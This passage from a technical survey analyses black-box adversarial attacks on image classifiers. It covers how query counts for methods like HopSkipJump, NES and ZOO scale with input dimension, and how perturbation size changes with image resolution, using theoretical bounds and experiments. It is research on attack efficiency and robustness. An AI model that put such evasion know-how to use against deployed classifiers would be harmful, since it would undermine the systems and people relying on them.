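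In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, HopSkipJump reached an average perturbation length of 11.65 on Inception-v4 after 10,000 untargeted queries. ARS-OPT-S reached 10.38 after 4,000, and PARS-OPT with two substitutes reached 9.91 after 2,000. But QEBA had reached 8.08 after 4,000, so attacks without substitutes had made most of this progress by 2020. The newer methods improved more on QEBA when attacking the Swin Transformer, where QEBA needed between 6,000 and 8,000 queries to match HopSkipJump's result after 10,000, and ARS-OPT-S needed 4,000.

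Multiplying the fourfold reduction by these later ones suggests that untargeted ℓ2 attacks on ImageNet now need roughly 10 times fewer queries than in 2017, or 20 times fewer with good substitutes. This estimate is rough because the two comparisons used different networks and perturbation sizes. Comparing the Boundary Attack's 1.2 million queries with a modern 10,000 would overstate the reduction, at more than a hundredfold, because the 1.2 million queries took the attack to convergence, at a much smaller perturbation. Success rates for RayS, ADBA and GuidedRay at a fixed ℓ∞ budget can't be compared with these query counts.

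The target model can matter more than the choice of attack. After 10,000 queries in untargeted attacks, Ma and colleagues measured an average perturbation of 4.57 for Sign-OPT on a vision transformer. Xu and colleagues measured 35.71 after the same number of queries on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. On CLIP, ARS-OPT averaged 24.02, and PARS-OPT with two substitute models averaged 8.38.

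## How the number of queries grows with input dimension

Extra input dimensions add little to a white-box attacker's work. Backpropagation computes all d partial derivatives of the loss at once, and Nesterov's *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (2011) states that this takes at most four times as much computation as evaluating the function once, whatever d is. *An Accelerated Directional Derivative Method for Smooth Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2018) gives a limit of five times and adds that the computer must keep every intermediate result in memory.

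A black-box attacker who uses one-sided finite differences needs d + 1 queries to estimate the whole gradient, where d is the number of input dimensions. That is 785 queries for an MNIST digit, 3,073 for a CIFAR-10 image and 150,529 for a 224×224 colour image. But attackers rarely need the whole gradient, so the number of queries depends on how accurate the estimate has to be.

### How accuracy depends on the number of directions

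Suppose the attacker picks B random directions v₁, …, v_B, each of length 1 and all perpendicular to each other, measures the slope of the loss along each one, and adds them up in proportion to their slopes:

ĝ = (slope along v₁) · v₁ + … + (slope along v_B) · v_B

The estimate is the projection of the true gradient g onto the space that the B directions span. For a complete set of d perpendicular directions, the squared cosines of their angles with g add up to 1, so each contributes 1/d on average and B of them contribute B/d. The cosine between the estimate and g is therefore about √(B/d).

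For the linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 3, −2), the score has slopes of 1, 4, 0 and −1 along the directions (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, −½, ½, −½), (½, ½, −½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). The squares of these slopes add up to 18, the squared length of the weight vector. The second direction accounts for 16/18 of that total and the third for none of it, so a single random direction can be nearly perfect or useless. With hundreds of directions, the quality of the estimate varies much less. At input dimension d = 784 with B = 196 random directions, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients usually lies between 0.45 and 0.55.

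| Input | d | Directions for a cosine of 0.5 | Directions for a cosine of 0.1 | Cosine from 25 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 196 | 8 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 768 | 31 | 0.09 |
| 224×224 colour image | 150,528 | 37,632 | 1,505 | 0.013 |

According to the formula Ma and colleagues derived for Sign-OPT, an attacker who sees only labels needs about 1.6 times as many directions as one who sees scores to reach the same cosine. Losing the scores therefore multiplies the number of directions by a constant but doesn't change how it grows with the input dimension d.

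The cosine an attacker needs depends on the perturbation budget. If the decision boundary is flat and the shortest adversarial perturbation has length ρ, moving in a direction with cosine c reaches the boundary after a distance of ρ/c. A cosine of 0.5 doubles the length of the perturbation, and a cosine of 0.1 makes it ten times as long. With an ℓ2 budget of ε, the attacker needs a cosine of ρ/ε, which takes about

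B = d · (ρ/ε)²

directions. This number is proportional to d only if the ratio ρ/ε stays the same. If larger inputs have smaller shortest perturbations relative to the budget, it grows more slowly than d, or not at all.

Spreading the directions over many steps makes little difference as long as the gradient stays roughly constant, because the estimates add up. The NES attack on Inception v3 used 25 directions per step on images with 268,203 values, so each estimate had a cosine of only about 0.01 with the true gradient. The median attack took 231 steps and used 5,775 directions in total, which would give a cosine of about 0.15 if the gradient had stayed fixed.

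### Bounds from optimisation without gradients

Derivative-free optimisation studies how to minimise a function using only its values, and it has general results on how the number of queries grows with input dimension. Nesterov notes that interest in the field faded once fast differentiation became available in the 1980s. One of his reasons for returning to it was that old "black-box software" computes only function values, which are also what an attacker gets from a classification service.

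His simplest method draws a random direction from a normal distribution, estimates the slope along it from two function values and moves downhill. For smooth convex functions (bowl-shaped, with no false minima), he proves that it needs at most about d times as many steps as ordinary gradient descent. The estimate equals the gradient on average, but its squared length averages up to d + 4 times that of the gradient, because each random direction is mostly perpendicular to the gradient. The method has to take much shorter steps to keep this sideways movement from undoing its progress. The journal version, *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions* (Nesterov and Spokoiny, 2015), gives the same factor of d.

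Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, proved that no other method can do much better in the worst case. They studied convex functions that are averages over random data, where the algorithm can evaluate the function at two or more points for the same random draw. Suppose the search region has radius R and the gradients have a typical length of at most G. After k steps, the remaining error is, up to constants,

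- RG/√k with full gradients
- RG√d/√k with two function values per step
- RG√(1 + d/m)/√k with slopes along m random directions per step

The gradient method needs on the order of 1/e² steps to reach an error of e, and the two-value method needs on the order of d/e². Duchi and colleagues showed that these rates are the best possible apart from constant factors.

More directions per step reduce the number of steps, but they hardly reduce the total number of queries. Each step with m directions takes m + 1 function values, so for every step of the gradient method the attacker makes about

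(1 + d/m) · (m + 1)

queries. On a 224×224 colour image, this comes to about 301,000 with one direction per step, 151,000 with 388 and 301,000 again with all 150,528. The constants in the bounds could change these numbers, but not the order of growth.

Noise can make the problem harder because, if each function value comes from a different random draw, the attacker can't cancel the noise by subtracting two values. Duchi and colleagues give a lower bound of order d²/e² for this case. A classifier that adds fresh noise to each answer puts an attacker in a similar position. For linear losses, however, single values are almost as good as pairs.

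Kinks are another complication, because the loss of a network built from piecewise linear units has many. Nesterov's bound for finite differences rises to order d² on functions with kinks. Duchi and colleagues reduced it to order d, up to a logarithmic factor, by moving the starting point a small random distance before measuring each slope. This makes the measurement unlikely to straddle a kink.

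These results apply only partly to attacks on networks. A network's loss isn't convex, and for non-convex functions Nesterov bounds only the time to reach a point where the gradient is small, which needn't be adversarial. The attacker also doesn't need the highest loss, only a wrong label within the budget. The lower bounds cover the worst function in a broad class, whose gradient could point anywhere. An attacker who knows something about the gradient in advance, for example that neighbouring pixels have similar slopes, may need fewer queries.

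### Guarantees from labels alone

The theory for label-only attacks began with Lowd and Meek's 2005 algorithm for linear classifiers, which uses a separate line search to measure each feature's weight. If each search takes L queries and the input has d features, the total is about L · d queries.

L grows very slowly. Suppose the attacker knows that an input at a distance of 40 evades the classifier and that the classifier blocks everything within 0.01, and wants to locate the boundary along a line to within 10%. A binary search that tests the geometric mean of its two limits at each step needs seven queries. Seven queries per feature come to 5,488 for an image of a digit, 21,504 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 1.05 million for a 224×224 colour image.

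Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended the problem to classifiers whose blocked or accepted region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Both regions of a linear classifier are convex. An anomaly detector that accepts everything inside a sphere has a convex accepted region. The attacker starts from a blocked input and looks for an accepted one whose distance from it is within a chosen factor F of the smallest possible.

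When the blocked region is convex, the number of queries depends on the norm. Under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, the set of inputs within distance C of the original has only 2d corners. Each corner changes a single feature by the full C. The attacker queries all of them:

1. If the classifier blocks every corner, convexity guarantees that it blocks everything in between, so the smallest evading change is larger than C.
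2. If it accepts a corner, the attacker has an evading input at distance C.
3. Either answer narrows the range, and the attacker repeats the test with a new C.

This takes at most 2dL queries, and the attacker never has to work out the shape of the whole boundary. Nelson and colleagues also give a version whose multiplier of d grows with √L instead of L, but at L = 7 its guarantee is no better. They prove that every algorithm for this family needs at least d queries in the worst case, so a guarantee proportional to d is close to the best possible.

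Under the ℓ2 norm, the same family requires an exponential number of queries. For any fixed factor F, every algorithm needs in the worst case at least

α^((d − 2)/2) queries, where α = F²/(F² − 1)

The table gives the resulting minimum for two values of F. In the first row, the general minimum of d queries is higher than the 51 that the formula gives for F = 10.

| Input | d | Within twice the minimum | Within ten times the minimum |
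|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | More than 10^48 | 784 |
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | More than 10^191 | 5 million |
| 224×224 colour image | 150,528 | More than 10^9,403 | More than 10^328 |

A round blocked region with one flat slice cut off shows why the number of queries can grow exponentially with the input dimension d. The attacker starts at the centre, and the nearest accepted input is in the middle of the cut. The rest of the boundary is all the same distance from the centre, so queries there don't indicate where the cut is. As d grows, the share of directions that pass through the cut shrinks exponentially. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the minimum number of queries is also exponential in d for any F below 2.

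The problem becomes easy again if the attacker accepts a poor approximation. Searching the 2d directions that each increase or decrease a single feature is enough to come within a factor of √d of the ℓ2 minimum. That factor is 28 for a 28×28 greyscale digit and 388 for a 224×224 colour image.

When the accepted region is convex instead, Nelson and colleagues' randomised algorithm works for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ and needs on the order of d⁵ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. For an image of a digit, d⁵ is about 3 × 10^14, so a polynomial number of queries can still be far more than any attacker could make.

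HopSkipJump's success within a few thousand queries is consistent with the exponential bound. The bound applies to algorithms that must work on every classifier in the family, which is a much stronger requirement than fooling one network. A network's boundary usually tilts, so nearby queries reveal which way to move, whereas the round region gives no such information. HopSkipJump also isn't guaranteed to find the nearest boundary point, and an attacker with a fixed number of queries doesn't need that point.

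### Query complexity and the shape of the boundary

In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) asked how many queries it takes to attack a distribution of inputs rather than one input. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task and the learning algorithm, but not the training data. After making q label queries, the attacker must choose a perturbation for every possible input without querying again. The query complexity is the smallest q for which some attacker, with probability at least 0.99 over the training data, causes at least half as many errors as the best white-box attacker with the same perturbation budget.

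If full access would allow errors on 40% of inputs, for example, the query-limited attacker has to cause errors on 20%. As in training a substitute model, the attacker makes the queries once rather than for each image, so the query counts aren't comparable with counts per image.

Their main lower bound comes from counting. With two classes, q queries have at most 2^q possible sequences of answers, so the attacker can choose among at most 2^q perturbation rules. Let s be the largest share of the possible trained classifiers on which any single rule succeeds. To succeed with probability 1 − κ, the attacker needs 2^q · s ≥ 1 − κ, or

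q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/s)

If no rule works on more than one in a million of the possible classifiers, an attacker needs at least 20 queries for a 99% chance of success. Głuch and Urbanke describe a learning algorithm for which this fraction is small as having high-entropy decision boundaries, because the boundary varies so much with the training data that the attacker can't guess it.

They applied the idea to two concentric spheres in d dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The task is to tell which sphere a point lies on. A quadratic neural network, which squares the output of each hidden unit, learns an ellipsoid as its boundary. In earlier experiments with d = 500, such a network had an estimated error rate of about 10^−20, yet perturbations of length 0.18 could make it misclassify about half the points.

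For these networks, Głuch and Urbanke argue that an attack needs at least order d queries. They prove this only for a simplified model in which the errors form a single randomly rotated cap on one of the spheres, and they give an attack on that model that needs order d queries. They conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack, because its errors form a more complicated pattern. An ellipsoid has on the order of d² parameters, so they suggest that an attack with order d² queries should exist, but they don't construct one. The two estimates are far apart at d = 500, where a centred ellipsoid has 125,250 free parameters, about 250 times d.

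Another of their theorems links the number of queries to accuracy. If the classifier's error rate is δ, a white-box attacker can raise it to η, and each point near the data has a probability of at most Cδ of being misclassified over random training sets, then the query complexity is at least log₂(η/(3Cδ)). With η = 0.5, C = 1 and the error rate of 10^−20 above, this lower bound is only 64 queries. Raising the bound by one query requires halving the error rate, so high accuracy alone guarantees little protection.

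Their two-dimensional example shows that the number of queries can depend on the classifier and the size of the training set as well as on d. The two classes lie on parallel line segments whose length grows with the number of training points, m. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, has a jagged boundary that depends on where each point falls. A black-box attacker needs on the order of m queries to attack it about as well as a white-box attacker could. A linear classifier trained on the same points has a straight boundary, which two binary searches are enough to locate, however large m is.

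### Measured query counts

ZOO performed worse relative to a white-box attack as images became larger, as expected of a method that estimates the gradient one coordinate at a time. Its perturbations were 1% longer than the white-box attack's on MNIST and 11% longer on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, they were more than three times as long, and some of ZOO's attacks failed.

Later attacks need far fewer than d queries. The table compares some results from the previous two sections with the number of input values.

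| Attack | Target | d | Queries | Queries as a share of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO, untargeted | Inception v3 | 268,203 | Up to 384,000 | 143% |
| NES, targeted | Inception v3 | 268,203 | 11,550 (median) | 4.3% |
| Bandit, untargeted, ℓ∞ | Inception v3 | 268,203 | 1,117 (average) | 0.4% |
| SimBA, untargeted | ResNet-50 | 150,528 | 1,665 (average) | 1.1% |
| HopSkipJump, untargeted, ℓ∞ | ResNet on CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 1,000 | 33% |
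| HopSkipJump, untargeted, ℓ∞ | ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 150,528 | 5,000 | 3.3% |

The two HopSkipJump rows give the closest comparison across input dimensions. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump found an adversarial example within 8/255 for about 70% of the images after 1,000 queries. On ImageNet, it found one within about 4/255 for half of the images after 5,000 queries. ImageNet inputs have 49 times as many values as CIFAR-10 inputs, but five times as many queries gave a comparable result.

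The Boundary Attack also appears to need more queries on larger inputs. Du, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks*, reported that it needs up to 400,000 queries for a simple CIFAR-10 network, while Brendel and colleagues reported about 1.2 million per image on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is about three times as high, although the two figures may be based on different stopping rules.

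None of these comparisons isolates the effect of dimension, because the datasets also differ in content and number of classes, and the networks differ in architecture and accuracy. These differences can have a larger effect than dimension. In the ZOO experiments, the white-box attack's average perturbation was about eight times shorter on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, so the CIFAR-10 images were much closer to the decision boundary despite having four times as many values. A cleaner test would be to train the same type of network on the same photographs at several resolutions and attack each network with the same budget.

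The perturbation budget probably explains much of the gap between these counts and d, because a large budget lets an attack succeed with a rough estimate of the gradient. With ε = 0.05 under ℓ∞, a perturbation of a 299×299 colour image can have an ℓ2 length of almost 26. The white-box attack in the ZOO experiments fooled Inception v3 with an average length of 0.37, about 70 times shorter. If the boundary were flat, an estimate with a cosine of 1/70 with the true gradient would be enough, which takes only about 55 directions by the formula above. Real attacks need more because boundaries curve and some images are much further from the boundary than others.

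### Searching a smaller space

The other way to use fewer queries is to restrict the search to a space with k dimensions, where k is much smaller than d. If this space contains a share s of the gradient's squared length, B random directions within it give a cosine of about

√(s · B/k)

instead of √(B/d). The restriction helps when s is larger than k/d, meaning that the smaller space contains more of the gradient than a random space of the same size would. But even if the attacker measures every direction in the space, the cosine can't exceed √s.

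An attacker might search for a 56×56 perturbation and enlarge it to fit a 224×224 image, which reduces the number of values to search from 150,528 to 9,408, or one sixteenth. Suppose the smaller space contains a quarter of the gradient's squared length. Reaching a cosine of 0.25 between the estimated and true gradients then takes 2,352 directions, compared with 9,408 in the full space. However, the cosine can't exceed 0.5, so on a flat boundary the perturbation must be at least twice as long as the shortest one. The attack then fails on any image whose shortest perturbation is more than half the allowed length, however many queries the attacker makes.

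Enlarging a low-resolution perturbation works when neighbouring pixels have similar gradients, as the bandit attack assumes. The attack's 6×6 tiles make the search space 36 times smaller, but they lowered the average number of queries by only 42% on the images that NES could also attack successfully. The number of queries can therefore fall by much less than the dimension does.

The benefit also depends on the network. QEBA, which adds a reduced search space to HopSkipJump, shortened the average perturbation after 10,000 untargeted queries by 69% on Inception-v4 but by only 34% on a Swin Transformer.

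Low-frequency patterns similarly restrict the search to gradual changes across the image. With them, SimBA needed fewer queries but succeeded slightly less often in targeted attacks. ZOO restricts the search only at first. The attacker makes the first, large improvements in a small space, then increases the perturbation's resolution when that space no longer helps.

Tiling can also mean repeating one small, detailed patch across the image instead of giving each block a single value. Willmott and colleagues searched for such a patch and cut off the last copies where they didn't fit. A 28×28 patch for a 224×224 colour image has 2,352 values, 64 times fewer than the image. They describe the same trade-off as above, in which a smaller patch makes the search easier but may lower the success rate. Changing one value in the patch changes the image in 64 places, and the effects cancel if the slopes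 there have different signs. Repetition should therefore suit Willmott and colleagues' universal perturbations better than attacks on a single photograph, because the slopes at different positions become more alike when averaged over many images.

Du and colleagues started from a uniform grey image so that all positions were alike. They used NES to estimate the gradient for a small region, repeated that estimate across the image, and continued until Inception v3 gave the target label. The attack always succeeded, using 1,701 queries on average. They report that repeating the region at least halved the average number of queries compared with their baselines. Their result isn't comparable with the targeted NES attack's 11,550 queries at ε = 0.05, because some of the reduction comes from an easier task in which they didn't limit visible changes or try to preserve an original image.

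An attacker with suitable data can choose the smaller space by principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of images varies most. For digit images, the attacker could search only the first 100 components instead of all 784 dimensions. But the classifier may be sensitive to directions in which the images hardly vary, which this search would exclude. Finding the components also requires images similar to the target's training data, so the attack may need fewer queries partly because the attacker has more data.

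## How the size of the perturbation changes with input dimension

A larger input gives an attacker more values to change, so each value may need to change less. Several theoretical arguments and most experiments on trained networks support this. But the total length of the perturbation often grows even as the change per pixel shrinks, so whether the perturbation gets smaller depends on how its size is measured.

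### The linear argument

Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples as the result of many small effects adding up. FGSM changes a linear classifier's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the input has d dimensions and the weights have an average absolute size of m, this change is εmd, which grows in proportion to d. Random noise that moves each coordinate up or down by ε changes the score much less, because most of its effects cancel. Its typical effect is ε times the ℓ2 length of the weight vector, which grows like √d. When the weights are equal in absolute size, FGSM therefore has √d times the effect of random noise, which is 28 times for an MNIST digit and 388 times for a 224×224 colour image.

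This doesn't prove that larger inputs are easier to attack, because the attacker has to overcome the original score, which can also grow with d. Suppose we replace each pixel with a 2×2 block of copies and give every copy the original weight. If the classifier has no constant term, its score and the sum of its absolute weights both become four times as large, so the attacker needs the same ε as before.

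Neural networks, however, usually start training with smaller weights when they have more inputs. A typical size is 1/√d, which keeps a unit's output in about the same range for any d. The sum of the absolute weights is then about √d, so the ε needed for a given change in the output shrinks like 1/√d. The ℓ2 length of the weight vector stays near 1, so the ℓ2 length of the perturbation needed doesn't change. An attacker would need one seventh of the change per value, but the same ℓ2 length, to move such a unit by the same amount on a 224×224 colour image as on a CIFAR-10 image.

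Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) applied this reasoning to whole networks and showed that untrained networks with random weights can respond more steeply to input changes as d grows. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) explain in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* that this work approximated each network by its gradient, which reduces the problem to linear classifiers. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved that a single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layer networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) covers random convolutional networks. A random network has learned nothing, so its adversarial examples can't come from flaws in the training data. But training changes the weights, so these results don't settle how a trained network behaves.

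### Concentration of measure

Another line of theory makes no assumption about the classifier and relies on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Suppose every value in an image is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and a classifier labels an image "bright" when the average exceeds 0.5. The shortest way to the decision boundary is to move all values by the same amount. The ℓ2 distance to the boundary is typically about 0.29, whatever the input dimension d. The distance between two such images grows with d, from about 11 at 28×28 pixels in greyscale to about 158 at 224×224 in colour.

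This is an example of concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, nearly all points lie close to any set that fills at least half of the space. On a sphere of radius 1, for instance, at least 62% of the points lie within 0.1 of a given half when d = 100, and at least 99.6% when d = 1,000.

*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) introduced the task with two concentric spheres that Głuch and Urbanke later analysed. A perfect classifier would put its boundary midway between the radii of 1 and 1.3, so that every point is 0.15 away from it in any number of dimensions. If a classifier instead gets a round cap covering 1% of the inner sphere wrong, a typical point on that sphere in d dimensions is about 2.3/√d from the cap, which is 0.10 at d = 500 and 0.01 at d = 50,000. Errors that cover the same area in other shapes are no further away, because a cap has the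 fewest points near it. The network with an estimated error rate of 10^−20 is consistent with this. At d = 500, a single cap of that size would be about 0.4 from a typical point, and the measured distance of 0.18 suggests that the network's errors were more scattered.

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) proves a similar limit for inputs made of d random bits. For any classifier with a constant error rate, the number of bits the attacker must flip to reach an error grows no faster than √d. With an error rate of 1%, the typical number is at most about 116 out of 10,000 bits (1.2%), or 1,160 out of a million (0.12%). The limit therefore becomes a smaller share of the input as d grows.

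These results need a classifier that makes some errors. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, removed that condition. They considered images in the cube [0, 1]^d and a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the cube. Let U be the highest probability density of the class, which equals 1 if its images are spread evenly over the whole cube. A random image from the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε, with a probability of at least

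1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

The published theorem has −2πε² in the exponent, a misprint that Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) corrected in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*. The proof has three steps:

1. The region with other labels fills at least half of the cube.
2. By concentration of measure, all but a share exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the cube lies within ε of that region.
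3. Only images in the remaining share are safe, and a class with maximum density U can have at most U times that share of its images there.

For evenly spread images and ε = 1, the guarantee is 99.3%. The formula doesn't contain d, so the same ℓ2 length is enough for an image of any size. The required change per value therefore shrinks like 1/√d, as in the linear argument with weights of size 1/√d. A length of 1 changes each value by about 9/255 when spread over a 28×28 digit, and by less than 1/255 when spread over a 224×224 colour image.

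The guarantee is much weaker for ℓ∞ attacks. If a classifier's output depends only on whether the first pixel is above 0.5, an attacker with ε = 8/255 can flip the label of only about 6% of evenly spread images, because changing the other pixels has no effect. Shafahi and colleagues note that their ℓ∞ bound is nearly tight, so a better proof wouldn't remove this weakness.

They also proved a bound for attackers who can change only a few values, but by any amount. If the images are evenly spread, 90% of digit images are vulnerable to a change in at most 49 of their 784 values. For 224×224 colour images, the limit is 672 of 150,528 values, or 0.45%.

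### When classes fill only a tiny part of the space

Images spread evenly over the cube look like television static. In real photographs, neighbouring pixels have similar values, so a class occupies a very small part of the cube and its maximum density U is huge. If a class of 784-pixel digit images filled only half of the range in each coordinate, U would be 2^784, or about 10^236. The bound would then give no guarantee for ε below about 0.47√d, which is equivalent to changing every pixel by almost half of its range.

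Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) used this gap to reply in *Adversarial examples might be avoidable*. As Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues summarise it, a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised, meaning that nearly all of its images fit into a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with d, at a rate that depends on the perturbation budget. Robustness is guaranteed if the localised classes are also far enough apart. For example, suppose one class contains only images within an ℓ2 distance of 1 from a black 28×28 image, and the other only images within 1 of a white one. The black and white images are 28 apart, so a classifier that picks the nearer of the two resists every perturbation shorter than 13. With larger images, it resists longer perturbations.

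Shafahi and colleagues listed some ways around their bound. A classifier could answer "don't know" outside small regions, though an attacker could still make the system useless by pushing images into the "don't know" region. The bound could also be avoided if the distribution of images had a very high density, but they acknowledged that nobody knows the exact distribution of real images.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how localised each class is in three datasets of real and generated images. For each class, they aligned a box with the directions in which its images vary most and computed the volume of the smallest such box that held every image. They then calculated λ = −ln(volume)/d, where d is the number of input dimensions. A larger λ means the class is more localised. This method needs more images than dimensions, so they used small images and produced at least 30,000 altered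 copies per class through flips, rotations, crops and similar changes. As image size increased from 32×32 to 96×96 pixels, the average λ rose from 0.80 to 2.91 for vegetable seeds, from 0.82 to 2.27 for food and from 1.28 to 2.70 for AI-generated pictures. For the seed images, the typical side of the box shrank from 0.45 to 0.05.

Part of this rise may come from the method. The 30,000 images give about ten per dimension at 32×32 pixels but barely more than one at 96×96. With so few images, a box can look thinner than the class really is. Many of the images were also copies of the same few hundred originals. But even the smallest values of λ make the bound useless. With λ = 0.80, it guarantees nothing unless the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change per value, exceeds λ/π, or about 0.25. Successful attacks had an MSE of about 0.0001 or less in most cases.

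When the data are localised, the proof that adversarial examples must exist no longer applies, but a robust classifier may still not exist. Whether one exists also depends on how far apart the classes are. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider this generally impossible to determine for real images, so they experimented on trained networks.

### The same pictures at four resolutions

To keep the content of the images the same, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues started with large images and scaled them down to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. The number of values ranges from 12,288 to 480,000. They used three tasks:

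- **VegSeed:** 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed.
- **Food-30:** 15,000 photographs of 30 kinds of food.
- **ResynthDB:** 17,411 AI-generated pictures, which the classifier has to match to one of ten image generators.

They trained four architectures (MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50 and a classifier on top of CLIP's image encoder) under four conditions: no defence, JPEG compression of the input, removal of noise from the input, and adversarial training. With three datasets and four resolutions, this makes 192 networks, each of which used images at a single resolution.

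The attack was PGD with small steps and no effective limit on distance. It stopped as soon as the label changed, which kept the perturbation close to the smallest that PGD could find. For each network, the researchers reported the MSE at which the attack had changed the labels of 90% of the correctly classified images. The table gives this MSE for the most robust of the 16 networks at each resolution. The ℓ2 length is √(d · MSE).

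| Dataset | Measure | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | MSE (× 10⁻⁵) | 66.7 | 10.0 | 7.36 | 4.32 |
| VegSeed | ℓ2 length | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | MSE (× 10⁻⁵) | 31.5 | 14.9 | 8.65 | 5.66 |
| Food-30 | ℓ2 length | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | MSE (× 10⁻⁵) | 7.11 | 3.75 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| ResynthDB | ℓ2 length | 0.93 | 1.36 | 1.13 | 1.25 |

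The MSE falls with each increase in resolution on all three datasets. On VegSeed it drops from 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ at the lowest resolution to 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ at the highest, equivalent to a typical change per value of 6.6/255 and 1.7/255 respectively. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples consistently become easier to construct as input dimension increases.

The total length (ℓ2 norm) of the perturbation rises over the same range, from 2.9 to 4.6 on VegSeed, though not steadily. Larger images make the attack easier if each pixel has to look unchanged, but harder if the attacker has a fixed ℓ2 budget. MSE is probably closer than ℓ2 length to what a viewer notices. An ℓ2 budget set on small images would make these large-image classifiers look more robust.

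If the ℓ2 length stayed constant, as in Shafahi and colleagues' bound for evenly spread images, the MSE would fall 39-fold from 64 to 400 pixels. If enlarging an image only repeated its pixels, the MSE wouldn't fall at all. The measured reductions lie between these two predictions, at about 15-fold for VegSeed, 6-fold for Food-30 and 22-fold for ResynthDB.

On VegSeed, the most robust network was an adversarially trained EfficientNet at 64 pixels and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at the other sizes. This change of network exaggerates the reduction in MSE. For the ResNet-50 alone, the MSE fell 5.6-fold, from 24.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 4.32 × 10⁻⁵. This matches the reduction on Food-30, where the adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust at every size.

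On both Food-30 and ResynthDB, the perturbation's MSE was lower at 400 pixels than at 64 for all 16 combinations of architecture and defence. Its total (ℓ2) length rose for all 16 on Food-30 but fell for seven of the 16 on ResynthDB. For an adversarially trained MobileNet on ResynthDB, the length fell from 0.93 to 0.32, so the model became easier to fool by both measures. The researchers suggest that the effect is stronger for tasks that depend on weak cues, such as telling image generators apart. Some of these perturbations may be too small to survive when the image is saved. For an undefended ResNet-50 on ResynthDB at 400 pixels, the typical change was about 0.06 of one step on the 0-to-255 scale, and rounding would erase a change of that size if it were evenly spread.

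The defence itself may also have been weaker on large images. The attack used in adversarial training took up to 200 steps of size 0.01 at every resolution. If 0.01 was the ℓ2 length of each step, as is usual for this kind of PGD, no training perturbation could be longer than 2. Spread evenly, a perturbation of that length changes each value by 4.6/255 in a 64×64 image but only 0.7/255 in a 400×400 image. This can't explain the whole trend, because it also appears in undefended networks.

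### The extra cost of a targeted attack

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also extended the theory to targeted attacks. If the classifier gives every class at least a share V₀ of the cube, their proof requires only an additional ℓ2 length of about

√(ln(1/V₀)/π)

to reach a chosen class. For 1,000 classes of equal volume, this is about 1.5. The extra length doesn't depend on d, so the extra change per value becomes negligible in large images. But the proof assumes the same bounded density that the researchers had found to be unrealistic, and it needs V₀ to stay the same as d grows.

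The table gives the MSE of targeted attacks divided by that of untargeted attacks, both measured at a 90% success rate on the most robust networks. It shows this ratio first averaged over target classes and then for the hardest target class.

| Dataset | Target class | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | Average | 3.82 | 3.32 | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| VegSeed | Hardest | 6.25 | 4.50 | 2.97 | 3.15 |
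| Food-30 | Average | 3.56 | 3.17 | 2.92 | 2.63 |
| Food-30 | Hardest | 5.46 | 5.00 | 4.15 | 4.41 |
| ResynthDB | Average | 3.46 | 2.27 | 2.52 | 3.90 |
| ResynthDB | Hardest | 6.46 | 3.41 | 3.71 | 6.48 |

The ratio falls overall on VegSeed and Food-30, but on ResynthDB it ends higher than it began. The researchers attribute the irregularities mainly to the tiny perturbations at high resolution, which make ratios sensitive to numerical error. They also note that the difference between the two MSE values shrinks everywhere. This is weaker evidence, because both values are shrinking, so their difference would shrink even if the ratio stayed the same.

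MSE grows with the square of length, so a ratio of MSE values also overstates how much longer targeted perturbations are. On Food-30, the average targeted perturbation was 1.9 times as long as the untargeted one at 64 pixels and 1.6 times as long at 400, so the ratio fell, as the theory predicts. But the additional length grew from about 1.7 to 3.2, whereas the theory would predict a constant of about 1.0 for 30 equal classes.

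### Enlarged digits and other resizing tests

Shafahi and colleagues tested the effect of dimension by enlarging MNIST digits. They replaced each pixel with a b×b block of identical pixels, which adds dimensions but no information. They proved that the best possible classifier is exactly as robust as before if the ℓ2 budget grows in proportion to b.

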